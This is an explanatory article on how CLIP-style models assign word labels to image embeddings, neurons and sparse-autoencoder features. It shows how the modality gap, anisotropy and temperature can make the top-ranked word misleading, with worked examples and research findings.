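# When CLIP similarity gives the wrong word: the modality gap, anisotropy and hubness in labels for neural representations

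## How does CLIP turn a representation into a word?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that places images and text in one vector space, so it can measure how well a piece of text fits a picture. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, and other groups have since built similar models. To find out what a neural network has learned, researchers use these models to compare a vector that represents an image, or some part of a network, with the vectors of many thousands of words, and use the closest word as a label. The procedure is fast and needs no human annotation. However, it can return a word that has little to do with what the vector represents, and some of these errors come from how the vectors are arranged in the space.

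### Two encoders and one space

A CLIP-style model has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and image and text embeddings have the same number of entries (512 in some versions, 1,024 in others). Software then usually scales every embedding to length 1, so that all images and texts become points on the same sphere.

The usual measure of closeness on that sphere is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

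cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. When both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

Training works on batches. As Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe it, the procedure takes N images with their N captions and adjusts both encoders so that each image becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other N − 1. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

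−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how heavily close competitors count. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images. This contest between right and wrong partners is what "contrastive" refers to. It has a consequence for anyone who reads the scores later: adding 0.3 to every similarity in the batch would multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore rewards differences between similarities, and gives no fixed meaning to a cosine of, say, 0.25.

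The best-known use of the shared space is zero-shot classification, in which the model gets no training examples for the task. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", embeds all of them, and assigns each image to the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with it. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, one of the smaller CLIP models ranks the right class first for 59.6% of images and a larger one does so for 75.3%. These figures measure classification, where the test images are labelled and the list of possible answers is short and sensible. Naming uses the same arithmetic, but with a much longer list and, in most cases, no correct answers to check against.

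### What receives a label

A single image is the easiest case because its embedding is already in CLIP's space, so one can rank words by their similarity to it directly. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rebuild the image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings, with no negative weights. This gives each image a short list of words (7 to 20 in their examples) instead of one. For one photograph, the list included "macro shot", which describes how the picture was taken rather than an object in it.

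A neuron in an image classifier unrelated to CLIP is harder to label because it has no embedding, only an activation, a number that measures how strongly it responds to a given picture. Oikarinen and Weng get round this by passing a set of pictures, called probe images, through both networks. They record the neuron's activation for each picture, then choose the word whose CLIP similarities to the same pictures best follow those activations.

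The third case is a direction in the embedding space that a further network has learned. The motive for looking at directions is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set out, is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, and so spreads them over many overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an embedding e as

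e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₕdₕ

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a decoder direction, and each z is the activation of the corresponding feature. An encoder computes the activations from e, and for any one embedding nearly all of them should be zero. In the classic version the training loss has two parts, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes the network to use few features at a time. Other versions, including the one in Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, simply keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. The SAE that Rao and colleagues use for most of their analysis has 8,192 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

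Neither part of that loss involves words or human concepts. Researchers hope the features can still be named because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode human-understandable concepts as directions that add together. It is unsettled how far this hope is justified for vision models. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on several image encoders and scored the features with the usual technical measures. They also used one language model to propose a concept for each feature and another to predict the feature's activations from that concept. The technical measures correlated neither with one another nor with the success of those predictions. For CLIP embeddings, Kaushik and colleagues note that many SAE features are active only for images or only for text, which is a problem for naming visual features with words.

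Still, a decoder direction has the same number of entries as an embedding, which lets Rao and colleagues compare it with word embeddings as if it were an image embedding.

### One ranking, step by step

All these methods choose the label from a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of words or short phrases. Oikarinen and Weng used 20,000 of the most common English words, and Rao and colleagues followed them. Bhalla and colleagues used the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of web images that many CLIP-style models are trained on. They kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, after dropping near-duplicates (entries with a cosine similarity above 0.9). The vocabulary in *Sparse CLIP* (2026) has 98,619 words.

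The accuracy of the chosen word depends a good deal on the vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is known because each neuron stands for one class. They used a separate language model to score how close the chosen word was to the true class name, with 1 being a perfect match. The average score was 0.42 with a 3,000-word vocabulary, 0.53 with 20,000 words, and 0.97 when the vocabulary was the list of class names. This is direct evidence about naming, though these neurons are unusually easy to name.

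Given a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the simplest ranking goes as follows.

1. Pass each word through the text encoder and scale the result to length 1. This gives a table with 20,000 rows, and it needs computing only once.
2. Take the vector to be named, v, which may be an image embedding or a decoder direction.
3. Compute the dot product of v with every row. This gives 20,000 scores.
4. Sort the scores and keep the word at the top.

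In a made-up two-dimensional example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let the vocabulary contain "dog" at (0.8, 0.6), "leash" at (0, 1) and "Tuesday" at (1, 0). Their scores are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so the label is "dog". Doubling the length of v would double all three scores without changing their order, so the length of v doesn't affect the label. Step 1 rescales the word vectors because a longer vector would otherwise give its word an advantage over its neighbours.

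The rows of the table all come from the text encoder, while v usually derives from images. In CLIP-style models, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the sphere, which is known as the modality gap. The procedure also has no "none of these" option, so it returns the top-ranked word even for a random vector. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from their vocabulary, two features that respond to different kinds of bridges received the labels "prague" and "lisbon", both cities with well-known bridges.

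### What counts as a misleading label

A misleading label is a top-ranked word that does not match the represented content, meaning what the image embedding, neuron or feature responds to. Evidence of that content must come from something other than the label's own score. It can be the pictures that activate a feature most strongly, the judgement of people who look at them, or a known answer such as the class of an output neuron. For example, "Prague" is misleading if the activating pictures show arch bridges from anywhere. Oikarinen and Weng report similar cases among neurons in the first layer of an image classifier. One that probably detects stripes was labelled "zebra", and one that seems to respond to blue was labelled "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made.

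A label can also be true but too general. Oikarinen and Weng marked such labels separately from wrong ones when they compared labelling methods. In their example, a rival method described a neuron for buses as "vehicles". Similarly, the SAE of Rao and colleagues had two features named "tree", although one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. When the researchers added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary, each feature received its own name.

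Recall and precision can describe the difference. Recall is the share of the inputs activating a neuron that the label covers, and precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label that activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) simulates an over-general label by adding random inputs to a perfect concept until it covers twice as many, which leaves recall at 1 and lowers precision to 0.5. It then tests whether a scoring method gives the enlarged concept a lower score. "Zebra" for a stripe detector has the opposite problem, low recall, because many of the things that activate the neuron are striped but are not zebras. The distinction is not always sharp, because a word can be partly right and people disagree. When two evaluators judged the labels of 500 neurons for Oikarinen and Weng, they gave the same verdict on 68.4% of them, although one gave a clear "yes" and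 the other a clear "no" in only 2.4% of cases.

A low score may mean that no word in the vocabulary fits or that the neuron has no simple content to name, so it does not in itself make a label misleading. One first-layer neuron was labelled "music", which looks wrong, but neither the human annotators nor a rival method found a clear concept for it either. It is sensible to withhold the label in such cases, and Oikarinen and Weng propose a cutoff for this purpose. Their score is not a plain cosine, but the same reasoning applies. On a scale where a matching label earns 1, a doubtful one 0.5 and a wrong one 0, labels above the cutoff averaged 0.75 and those below it 0.53. The researchers chose the cutoff to reach 0.75, so that figure partly reflects their choice. The overlap between the groups is more informative, since many labels below the cutoff were at least partly right and some above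 it were doubtful or wrong. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the same labelling method to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, sets its cutoffs adaptively because not every neuron can be expected to have a clear label. Either kind of cutoff removes low-scoring labels but leaves wrong words that score highly.

### What people do with the labels

Wrong labels can do harm because people act on labels rather than using them only as figure captions. Bhalla and colleagues used word lists to look for spurious correlations, which are accidental regularities in a dataset that a model might learn in place of the intended concept. In CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs, they found "bra" and "swimwear" among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing terms in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They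 then checked the pictures by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underclothes, or partly undressed. The hand count establishes the bias, but the researchers used the words to decide where to look, so a wrong word would have misdirected their search.

The same group used labels to edit what a model can detect. For images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, they set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in each image's word list and ran zero-shot classification on what remained. Accuracy at telling whether a person wore glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy on gender hardly changed (0.97 to 0.96). Although the experiment tested classification, it is also relevant to naming, because the words must have carried much of the information about glasses for their removal to lower accuracy this much.

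Labels matter most in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores an image on a set of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Rao and colleagues built one on their SAE features and tested it on Waterbirds-100, where every training image shows a land bird against land or a water bird against water, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds. They limited the classifier to five features per class, named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic" for land birds, and "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" for water birds. They used these names to sort the features by hand into bird and non-bird, then deleted the non-bird features. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for water birds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%.

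So the names, taken together, were good enough for that edit, but they do not all look equally reliable. "Clic" is not an ordinary English word, and "landing" could describe a jetty or a duck coming down on a pond. If the top-ranked word for a gull feature had been "beach", the researchers would have deleted a feature that the classifier needed, and they could not have spotted the mistake from the list of names.

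## Why do image and text embeddings lie in separate regions?

CLIP's image and text embeddings stay in separate regions, even though training moves each image towards its own caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described this modality gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022) and found it in models for photographs, videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

The gap is easy to miss because most applications compare an image only with texts, which all lie on the same side of it. It becomes obvious when images and texts are ranked together. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, put photographs and captions in a shared search index and looked for each query's partner in the other modality. Items in the query's own modality almost always took the top places, and the average retrieval score was 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other evidence on the gap comes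 from measuring the embeddings themselves, and some comes from tests of retrieval and zero-shot classification. None of the experiments below named neurons or features.

### Distance and separability

The simplest measure starts from the gap vector, the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of image i and yᵢ is the embedding of its caption, both of length 1. The length of Δ is the distance between the two means, which can range from 0 to 2. For CLIP, Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 on 5,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

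Expanding the square shows what this distance means in terms of cosine similarity:

‖Δ‖² = (average image–image cosine) + (average text–text cosine) − 2 × (average image–text cosine)

A large gap therefore means that items of the same kind are, on average, more similar than items of different kinds, whatever they depict.

Another measure is how accurately a classifier separates image embeddings from text embeddings. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) trains a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, on 80% of the embeddings and tests it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing and suggests that the two sets overlap, while 100% means that a flat boundary separates them completely.

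These measures can disagree because the distance between means doesn't reflect how widely the embeddings spread around them. Suppose the means are 0.06 apart. If each set extends 0.5 from its mean in that direction, the two overlap almost entirely, but if each extends only 0.01, a boundary halfway between them makes no mistakes. Two sets can also share a mean but differ in shape, like a ball inside a hollow shell. The distance between their means is then zero and a linear classifier does little better than chance, although a curved boundary would separate them perfectly. A small distance between means is therefore weak evidence that the modalities have merged.

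Fahim and colleagues' distances may not be on the same scale as the 0.82 above. Their formula squares the distance, but they give its range as 0 to 2, which fits the unsquared distance.

### Two encoders start in different cones

*Mind the Gap* argues that the separation begins before training. Liang and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of 5,000 embeddings within each of three networks: an ordinary image classifier, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. The averages were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, respectively, and even the least similar pair had a positive cosine. The cosine of two random directions in 512 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. The embeddings of each network therefore lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy.

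Untrained networks have even narrower cones than trained ones, although earlier research on language models had attributed this crowding to training with very unequal word frequencies. In an image classifier with random weights, the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.99, and the effect persisted when the inputs were random noise.

The main source seems to be the non-linear step that follows each layer's matrix multiplication. A common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Take the vectors (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are at right angles and so have a cosine of 0. ReLU turns the first into (1, 0) and leaves the second alone, and their cosine rises to 0.71. Liang and colleagues proved a general version of this for a wide layer with random weights and biases. With high probability, the layer and its ReLU raise the cosine of two vectors u and v whenever

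cos(u, v) < 2 / (r + 1/r)

where r is the ratio of their lengths. For vectors of equal length the right-hand side is 1, so the condition covers every pair that does not already point the same way. Repeating the step over many layers narrows the cone. In their experiments, random networks without a non-linear step showed little of the effect, whereas two layers with another common non-linearity, the sigmoid, were enough for an average cosine of 0.99.

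The position of the cone depends on the random weights. The researchers initialised the same network 25 times, fed it the same data each time, and got 25 distinct cones. A CLIP-style model has two encoders with separate random weights, so its image and text embeddings start out apart. By this account, the initial gap does not come from the difference between pictures and language, since two copies of one encoder with different random weights would show it even on identical inputs.

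### Training does not bring them together

CLIP's training loss can preserve the gap that exists before training. Liang and colleagues moved the trained model's image and text embeddings toward each other along the line between their means, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the two sets approached each other. This rise gradually disappeared at higher temperatures, and closing the gap then lowered the loss.

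This test only moves the finished embeddings along a single line. Moving them closer together makes the loss worse, but a model that had learned a different arrangement might do equally well without a gap. Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence because the encoders can adapt. When CLIP was fine-tuned at six temperatures between 0.01 and 1, the gap narrowed steadily as the temperature rose, and at 0.1 and 1 it shrank greatly or closed.

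"Mind the Gap" also reports on two models trained from scratch on MSCOCO at a temperature of 0.01. The first had the usual random start, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. The second started with its text embeddings rotated onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. So the loss can create a large gap almost from nothing, although the starting position still affects the final size.

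Results from a model with only one encoder also suggest that the gap can form without separate starting cones. Tschannen, Mustafa and Houlsby (2022), in *CLIPPO*, trained a single image encoder on photographs and on captions rendered as images. Photographs and captions still formed two clusters, with a gap only slightly smaller than that of a comparable two-encoder model. Rendered text looks very different from a photograph, so even a shared encoder may place them apart at first. When the researchers added pairs of consecutive sentences to the training data, the clusters overlapped. They suggest that contrasting sentences with one another pushes the text embeddings to spread out.

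This fits an observation by Fahim and colleagues about the standard loss. The loss contrasts images with texts but never directly compares two images or two texts, so no term in it pushes embeddings of the same modality apart.

### A gap with one modality and perfect pairs

By 2024 researchers suspected several causes, and Fahim and colleagues tried to remove them all at once. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, so there was only one modality. They moved the second encoder's embeddings into the cone of the first, which removed the initial gap. Each training pair was two copies of the same image, which ruled out mismatched pairs. They then trained on 2,048 images for about 1,200 passes through the data, until the loss reached zero.

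The distance between the means rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, but the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers conclude that the contrastive loss itself produces the separation, and propose the name "contrastive gap". Because training ran to zero loss, the result also counts against a suggestion by Shi and colleagues (2023), which *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) summarises as attributing the gap to insufficient training.

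However, the experiment explains why image and text embeddings are separable better than it explains the distance between them. With every suspected cause removed, the two sets still became perfectly distinguishable, but their means stayed close together. Something else must therefore cause most of the much larger distance in ordinary CLIP models, and the suspected causes remain candidates.

The gap also seems to depend on the number of dimensions. When Fahim and colleagues trained a version of CLIP with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 real image-caption pairs, the image and caption embeddings started in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged as rings and then spread over the whole sphere. In 512 dimensions, the loss can be low even when the embeddings occupy only a small part of the space.

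### Low temperature and mismatched pairs

In a mismatched pair, the image lies closer to another image's caption than to its own, perhaps because the caption is wrong or because two photographs show nearly the same scene. Liang and colleagues simulated six image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, two of them mismatched. At low temperature, moving the texts towards the images raised the loss, as in the real model. After the researchers repaired the two mismatched pairs, moving the texts closer no longer raised the loss.

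A simplified case shows why this happens. Let g be a direction of length 1, and suppose that every image embedding has the coordinate a along g and every text embedding has −a, so that the gap is 2a. Write x′ and y′ for the remaining parts of an image and a text, at right angles to g and rescaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is then

x·y = (1 − a²)(x′·y′) − a²

The last term adds the same constant to every similarity, so it cancels in the loss. The factor 1 − a² shrinks all the differences between scores, which has the same effect on the loss as raising the temperature from τ to τ/(1 − a²).

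The gap lowers the loss when the model ranks a pair incorrectly and raises it when the model ranks the pair correctly. Consider a temperature of 0.01 and one competing caption whose x′·y′ differs from that of the correct caption by 0.05. If the wrong caption is ahead, the loss for that image is about 5.01 without a gap and 4.18 with a gap of 0.82. If the right caption is ahead, the same gap raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.016. The gap therefore reduces the loss on one misranked pair far more than it increases the loss on one correctly ranked pair. At a temperature of 1, both changes are about 0.004, so a smaller gap gives a lower total loss when most pairs are ranked correctly, as is usually the case.

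Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, make a related argument for the limit of very low temperature. If aᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i then approaches

(maxⱼ aᵢⱼ − aᵢᵢ) / τ

This is zero when the image's own caption comes first. If the encoders cannot rank every pair correctly, the model can still reduce the loss by pulling all the similarities towards their average, without changing the order of the captions. The researchers equate the resulting narrow range of scores with the modality gap. This step is less certain than the rest of the argument, because crowding each modality into a narrower cone would also compress the scores, and the formula does not determine how far apart the means should be.

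Their experiment supports the role of temperature more directly. They trained two image encoders with identical initial weights on differently distorted views of the same handwritten digits, so there was no difference in modality and no gap at the start. After training at a temperature of 0.01, the mean embeddings were 0.75 apart and a linear classifier could tell the encoders apart with 100% accuracy. At a temperature of 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and above roughly that temperature the classifier did no better than chance. CLIP learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01, which would keep it in the range that produced a gap. The threshold comes from a very small network and may be different in a full-sized model.

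The 0.75 is also much larger than the 0.06 that Fahim and colleagues found with identical pictures. Random rotation, cropping and noise make some digits hard to match, whereas identical pictures allow a perfect ranking. This difference would be expected if ranking errors cause much of the distance. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also used different networks and data.

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion with a different method in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*. They analyse training as gradient flow, a continuous movement of the embeddings down the slope of the loss, and derive how temperature and mismatched pairs influence the gap during training. Controlling the temperature and swapping information between the modalities reduced the gap in their models.

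Researchers have not agreed on a single cause. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap to captions that leave out much of what the image shows, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* objects that most of the explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs. The experiments still suggest that random initialisation creates an initial gap, training at low temperature maintains or recreates it, and mismatched pairs widen it.

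### One direction carries most of the distance

Whatever its cause, the gap lies mostly along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena examined 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using models from OpenAI's CLIP and from SigLIP, Google's family of CLIP-style models. For each combination, they pooled the image and text embeddings from half of the data and found the leading principal direction, the one along which the pooled embeddings vary most. This direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared length of the gap vector measured on the other half.

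The calculation squares the cosine between the gap vector and the leading direction. In the weakest case the cosine was 0.9718, so its square was 0.944.

An embedding's position along this direction also perfectly identified whether it came from an image or a text. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image lies further towards the image side than a randomly chosen text, was 1.0. It was between 0.437 and 0.781 for the second principal direction and averaged 0.500, which is chance, for random directions.

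The difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding is a single vector, so in any one dataset it lies along one direction by definition. The finding is informative because this direction is also the main axis of variation in the pooled embeddings and stays nearly the same across samples and datasets. The percentages describe only how the squared distance between the means divides up. They do not cover other differences between the two sets, so they do not show that the modalities differ in only one direction.

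Those other differences remain when the means coincide. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's mean from its embeddings, the image and text distributions were still distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations. The remaining variation was spread across several directions in all 23. Some of it is useful content, since certain directions that hardly distinguished images from texts clearly affected classification and retrieval. Some of it may be a difference in shape. Levi and Gilboa, as summarised by Mager and colleagues, found that image and text embeddings lie on two distinct ellipsoidal shells, and aligning the shells' centres does not make them identical.

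### Larger encoders have smaller gaps

In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained every combination of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million). They measured the gap on 5,000 MSCOCO pairs for the 30 models trained on the larger of their two datasets, about 11 million image-caption pairs. The distance between the mean image and text embeddings fell fairly steadily as either encoder grew, except for a small rise at the largest text encoders when the image encoder was one of the two largest.

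For most image encoders, zero-shot performance improved as the text encoder grew, then declined. With an 86-million-parameter image encoder, for instance, the average score over 30 classification and retrieval tasks fell from 38.4% with a text encoder of 37 million parameters to 37.6% with one of 145 million. The gap did not reverse in this way, and the researchers conclude that it may not be enough to explain zero-shot performance.

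Two other measures, alignment and image uniformity, together predicted performance well. Alignment is the average squared distance between an image and its own caption, and image uniformity describes how evenly image embeddings spread over the sphere. A linear model using both explained 81% of the variation in performance between models with embeddings measured on MSCOCO, and 88% on Flickr30k, another captioned photo collection. Each prediction was for a model left out of the fit. No single measure explained much more than half of the variation.

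The link between alignment and the gap helps to explain why distance alone is a poor guide:

average ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² = ‖Δ‖² + average ‖(xᵢ − yᵢ) − Δ‖²

The first term on the right is the squared gap, an offset that is the same for every pair. The second measures how far individual pairs depart from that offset. A model can have a small gap and still place images close to the wrong captions, because the means do not depend on which image is paired with which text.

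Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO while raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.70. The distance between the image and text means fell to 0.02, and a linear classifier could no longer separate the modalities. After ordinary fine-tuning, the distance was 0.88 and the separation was almost perfect. Yet zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 15.5% at the higher temperature, compared with 51.9% after ordinary fine-tuning.

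## Can the gap change which word comes first?

The gap can change which word comes first, but only if it affects some words' similarity to an image more than others'. If it lowered every word's similarity by the same amount, the same word would still come first. The experiments below show that the differences between words are large enough to change answers in zero-shot classification. They tested rankings of class names, captions or search results, and none tested labels for neurons or features.

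### Mean score and image-specific part

Take a reference set of images and let m be their mean embedding. Any image embedding x is then m plus a remainder d, and the score of a word t splits in the same way:

x·t = m·t + d·t

The term m·t is the word's mean score over the reference set, because the dot product of t with the mean image embedding equals the average of its dot products with all the image embeddings. It is the same for every image. The image-specific part, d·t, is how far the word's score for this image is above or below that mean, and it averages zero over the reference set.

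Suppose that a photograph shows a dog, and that the vocabulary contains "dog" and an irrelevant word, say "Tuesday". The numbers are made up.

| | Mean score, m·t | Image-specific part, d·t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| "Tuesday" | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| "dog", equal mean scores | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| "Tuesday", equal mean scores | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

In the first pair, "Tuesday" scores 0.01 higher than "dog", although the photograph raises "dog" further above its mean score. In the second pair, the words have the same mean score and "dog" scores 0.05 higher. This lead would be the same whether the shared mean were 0.20 or −0.50, because subtracting one score from another cancels any offset that all words share.

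In general, a wrong word q overtakes the right word r when

m·q − m·r > d·r − d·q

which here is 0.06 > 0.05. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, prove the equivalent condition for an embedding that consists of a content part and a part specific to its modality. Their proof covers cosine similarity as well as the dot product, since the length of the image vector does not affect the order. They also derive a safety margin. If the offsets of all candidates lie within ε of one another, any lead in content larger than ε survives. For the photograph above, mean scores less than 0.05 apart could not have put "Tuesday" first.

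Their work is less clear about how often real offsets exceed that margin. The same appendix describes the modality part as varying significantly between candidates, and later as so nearly orthogonal to them that rankings should stay the same.

The split also shows that the two modality means affect naming differently. Subtracting m from the image removes m·t from each word's score, and m·t can be different for every word. Subtracting the mean word embedding w from every word removes w·x, which is the same for all words given one image, so their order doesn't change (unless one then rescales the words to length 1). The roles swap when the word is fixed and images are ranked. In *Hide and Seek*, for example, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) subtract a mean text embedding from a concept's vector before searching a collection for the 50 images that match it best. Here w·x varies from image to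 image, so the subtraction can change which images they find.

### The gap's share of the mean score

If the gap vector Δ is measured from the mean word embedding w, then m = w + Δ, and the mean score of a word has two sources:

m·t = w·t + Δ·t

The gap's share is Δ·t. It is usually negative, which is why even a correct word gets a low cosine with its image. It leaves the ranking alone if it has the same value for every word, or in geometric terms if the gap vector is at right angles to the difference between any two words. Even then the mean scores could differ through w·t, the word's similarity to the average word, so a harmless gap would not rule out the "Tuesday" error. (Why some words have high mean scores is a question of its own.)

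Whether Δ·t is the same for every word therefore has to be measured, and the early answer was that it nearly is. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) describes the gap as approximately a constant vector, orthogonal to the span of the image and text embeddings. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) state the condition more carefully in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* They subtract each modality's mean from its embeddings and test whether the remainders are orthogonal to the gap vector. In the models and datasets they examined, the cosines between the remainders and the gap vector were close to 0.

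They also offer an explanation based on training. When the image and text embeddings start as two tight clusters far apart, the contrastive loss first shrinks each cluster's spread along the line between them. Chowers and colleagues prove that once all images share one coordinate on that line and all texts share another, further training does not change these coordinates and aligns the pairs in the remaining directions. The proof assumes that the loss's soft matching of images to texts stays balanced, with no item getting more than its share of the matches. In their simulations, this balance held approximately late in training but not at the start.

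If the right angle were exact, moving all the words along the gap vector would not change any image's nearest word, as Chowers and colleagues also prove. Closing the gap this way could then neither cause nor fix a wrong label.

But they report that in real models the gap vector is not completely orthogonal, and a small departure can matter. Liang and colleagues report a gap of 0.82 for CLIP and an average cosine of 0.51 between texts, which puts a typical text about 0.70 from the text mean. If the vector from the mean to such a text has a cosine of 0.05 with the gap vector, the gap changes the word's score by 0.82 × 0.70 × 0.05, or about 0.03. Two words with cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 would differ by nearly 0.06, as much as the difference that put "Tuesday" ahead of "dog". Cosines of this size are common even between random directions in 512 dimensions.

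To avoid this problem, Chowers and colleagues remove the part of the gap vector that lies along directions in which the texts vary, then shift the texts along what remains. This shift cannot change zero-shot accuracy. The exact method probably won't work for naming, because a vocabulary of 20,000 varied words will normally vary in all 512 dimensions, leaving nothing to shift along. Their approximate version ignores directions in which the texts vary little. With a threshold of 5% of the variance, it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet and MSCOCO, by less than 1%.

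Even when the gap doesn't change the ranking, it may make the ranking more sensitive to noise. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under the right-angle condition, random noise in the text embeddings is more likely to change an image's nearest text when the gap is large. Noise gives each word a slightly different coordinate along the gap, and because the image has a large component in that direction, these small differences affect the scores. In their experiments, closing the gap made answers more stable when they added artificial noise or stored the embeddings at low precision. It also raised accuracy on visual questions after they reworded the candidate answers, although their theory does not cover the kind of noise that rewording produces. Labels that change when the vocabulary uses "a photo of a dog" instead of "dog" could have a similar cause, but they did not test this.

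### What happens when the offset is removed

Sharma and Saxena measured the word-dependent part directly. Their analysis uses the leading principal direction, along which most of the gap lies. Call it v, with length 1. An image has the coordinate x·v along it, which they write as the average for images, a, plus the image's own deviation, r. A text likewise has the coordinate b + q, where b is the average for texts and q is the text's deviation. Their score decomposition, in slightly different notation, is

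x·t = S⊥ + A + B + C + D

with

- S⊥, the similarity in all the directions at right angles to v
- A = ab, a constant for image–text pairs
- B = aq, which depends on the word but not on the image
- C = br, which depends on the image but not on the word
- D = rq, which depends on both

When one image is ranked against many words, A and C are the same for every word, so the order depends only on S⊥, B and D. In the terms used above, A and B belong to the word's mean score and C and D to the image-specific part, while S⊥ contains some of each. B lets the gap favour one word over another equally for every image. If the average image coordinate a is 0.4, a word that lies 0.05 further along v than another gets 0.02 more from B.

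To see how much B matters, Sharma and Saxena subtracted the same vector, av, from every image embedding and left the class names unchanged. This removes A + B from each class's score. If all class names had the same coordinate along v, no prediction could change.

They ran the test with two CLIP models and one SigLIP model on five datasets: ImageNet, two sets of small photographs, satellite images and pictures of house numbers. They estimated v and a on half of the data, applied them to the other half, and repeated this for five splits. On average, 27.07% of predictions changed. Accuracy fell from 60.71% to 58.65%, with 7.82% of all examples going from right to wrong and 5.76% from wrong to right. The remaining changes, 13.49% of examples, replaced one wrong class with another. These changes do not affect accuracy, but when naming neurons, they would change the label.

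Scores rebuilt from S⊥ and B alone reproduced 93.84% of the changes. Adding D raised this to more than 99.99%, as expected when the two omitted terms are the same for every class.

The gap therefore influences which text comes first, and on these datasets it helped slightly more often than it hurt. This may be because the contrastive loss depends only on total scores, so the encoders can use a text's coordinate along the gap to compensate for errors in its other coordinates. Removing the offset would then leave those errors uncorrected.

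A second possibility is that the offset works as a base rate. Suppose that for a blurry photograph of a dog, the image-specific part of the score favours "wolf" over "dog" by 0.09 to 0.04. If the mean score is 0.24 for "dog" and 0.18 for "wolf", "dog" wins by 0.28 to 0.27, and rightly, since dogs are much more common in photographs. The same numbers gave the wrong word in the earlier example, so we cannot tell from the scores in one ranking whether a high mean score has caused an error or prevented one. Sharma and Saxena conclude only that the effect depends on how the offset lines up with the class texts, and their test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

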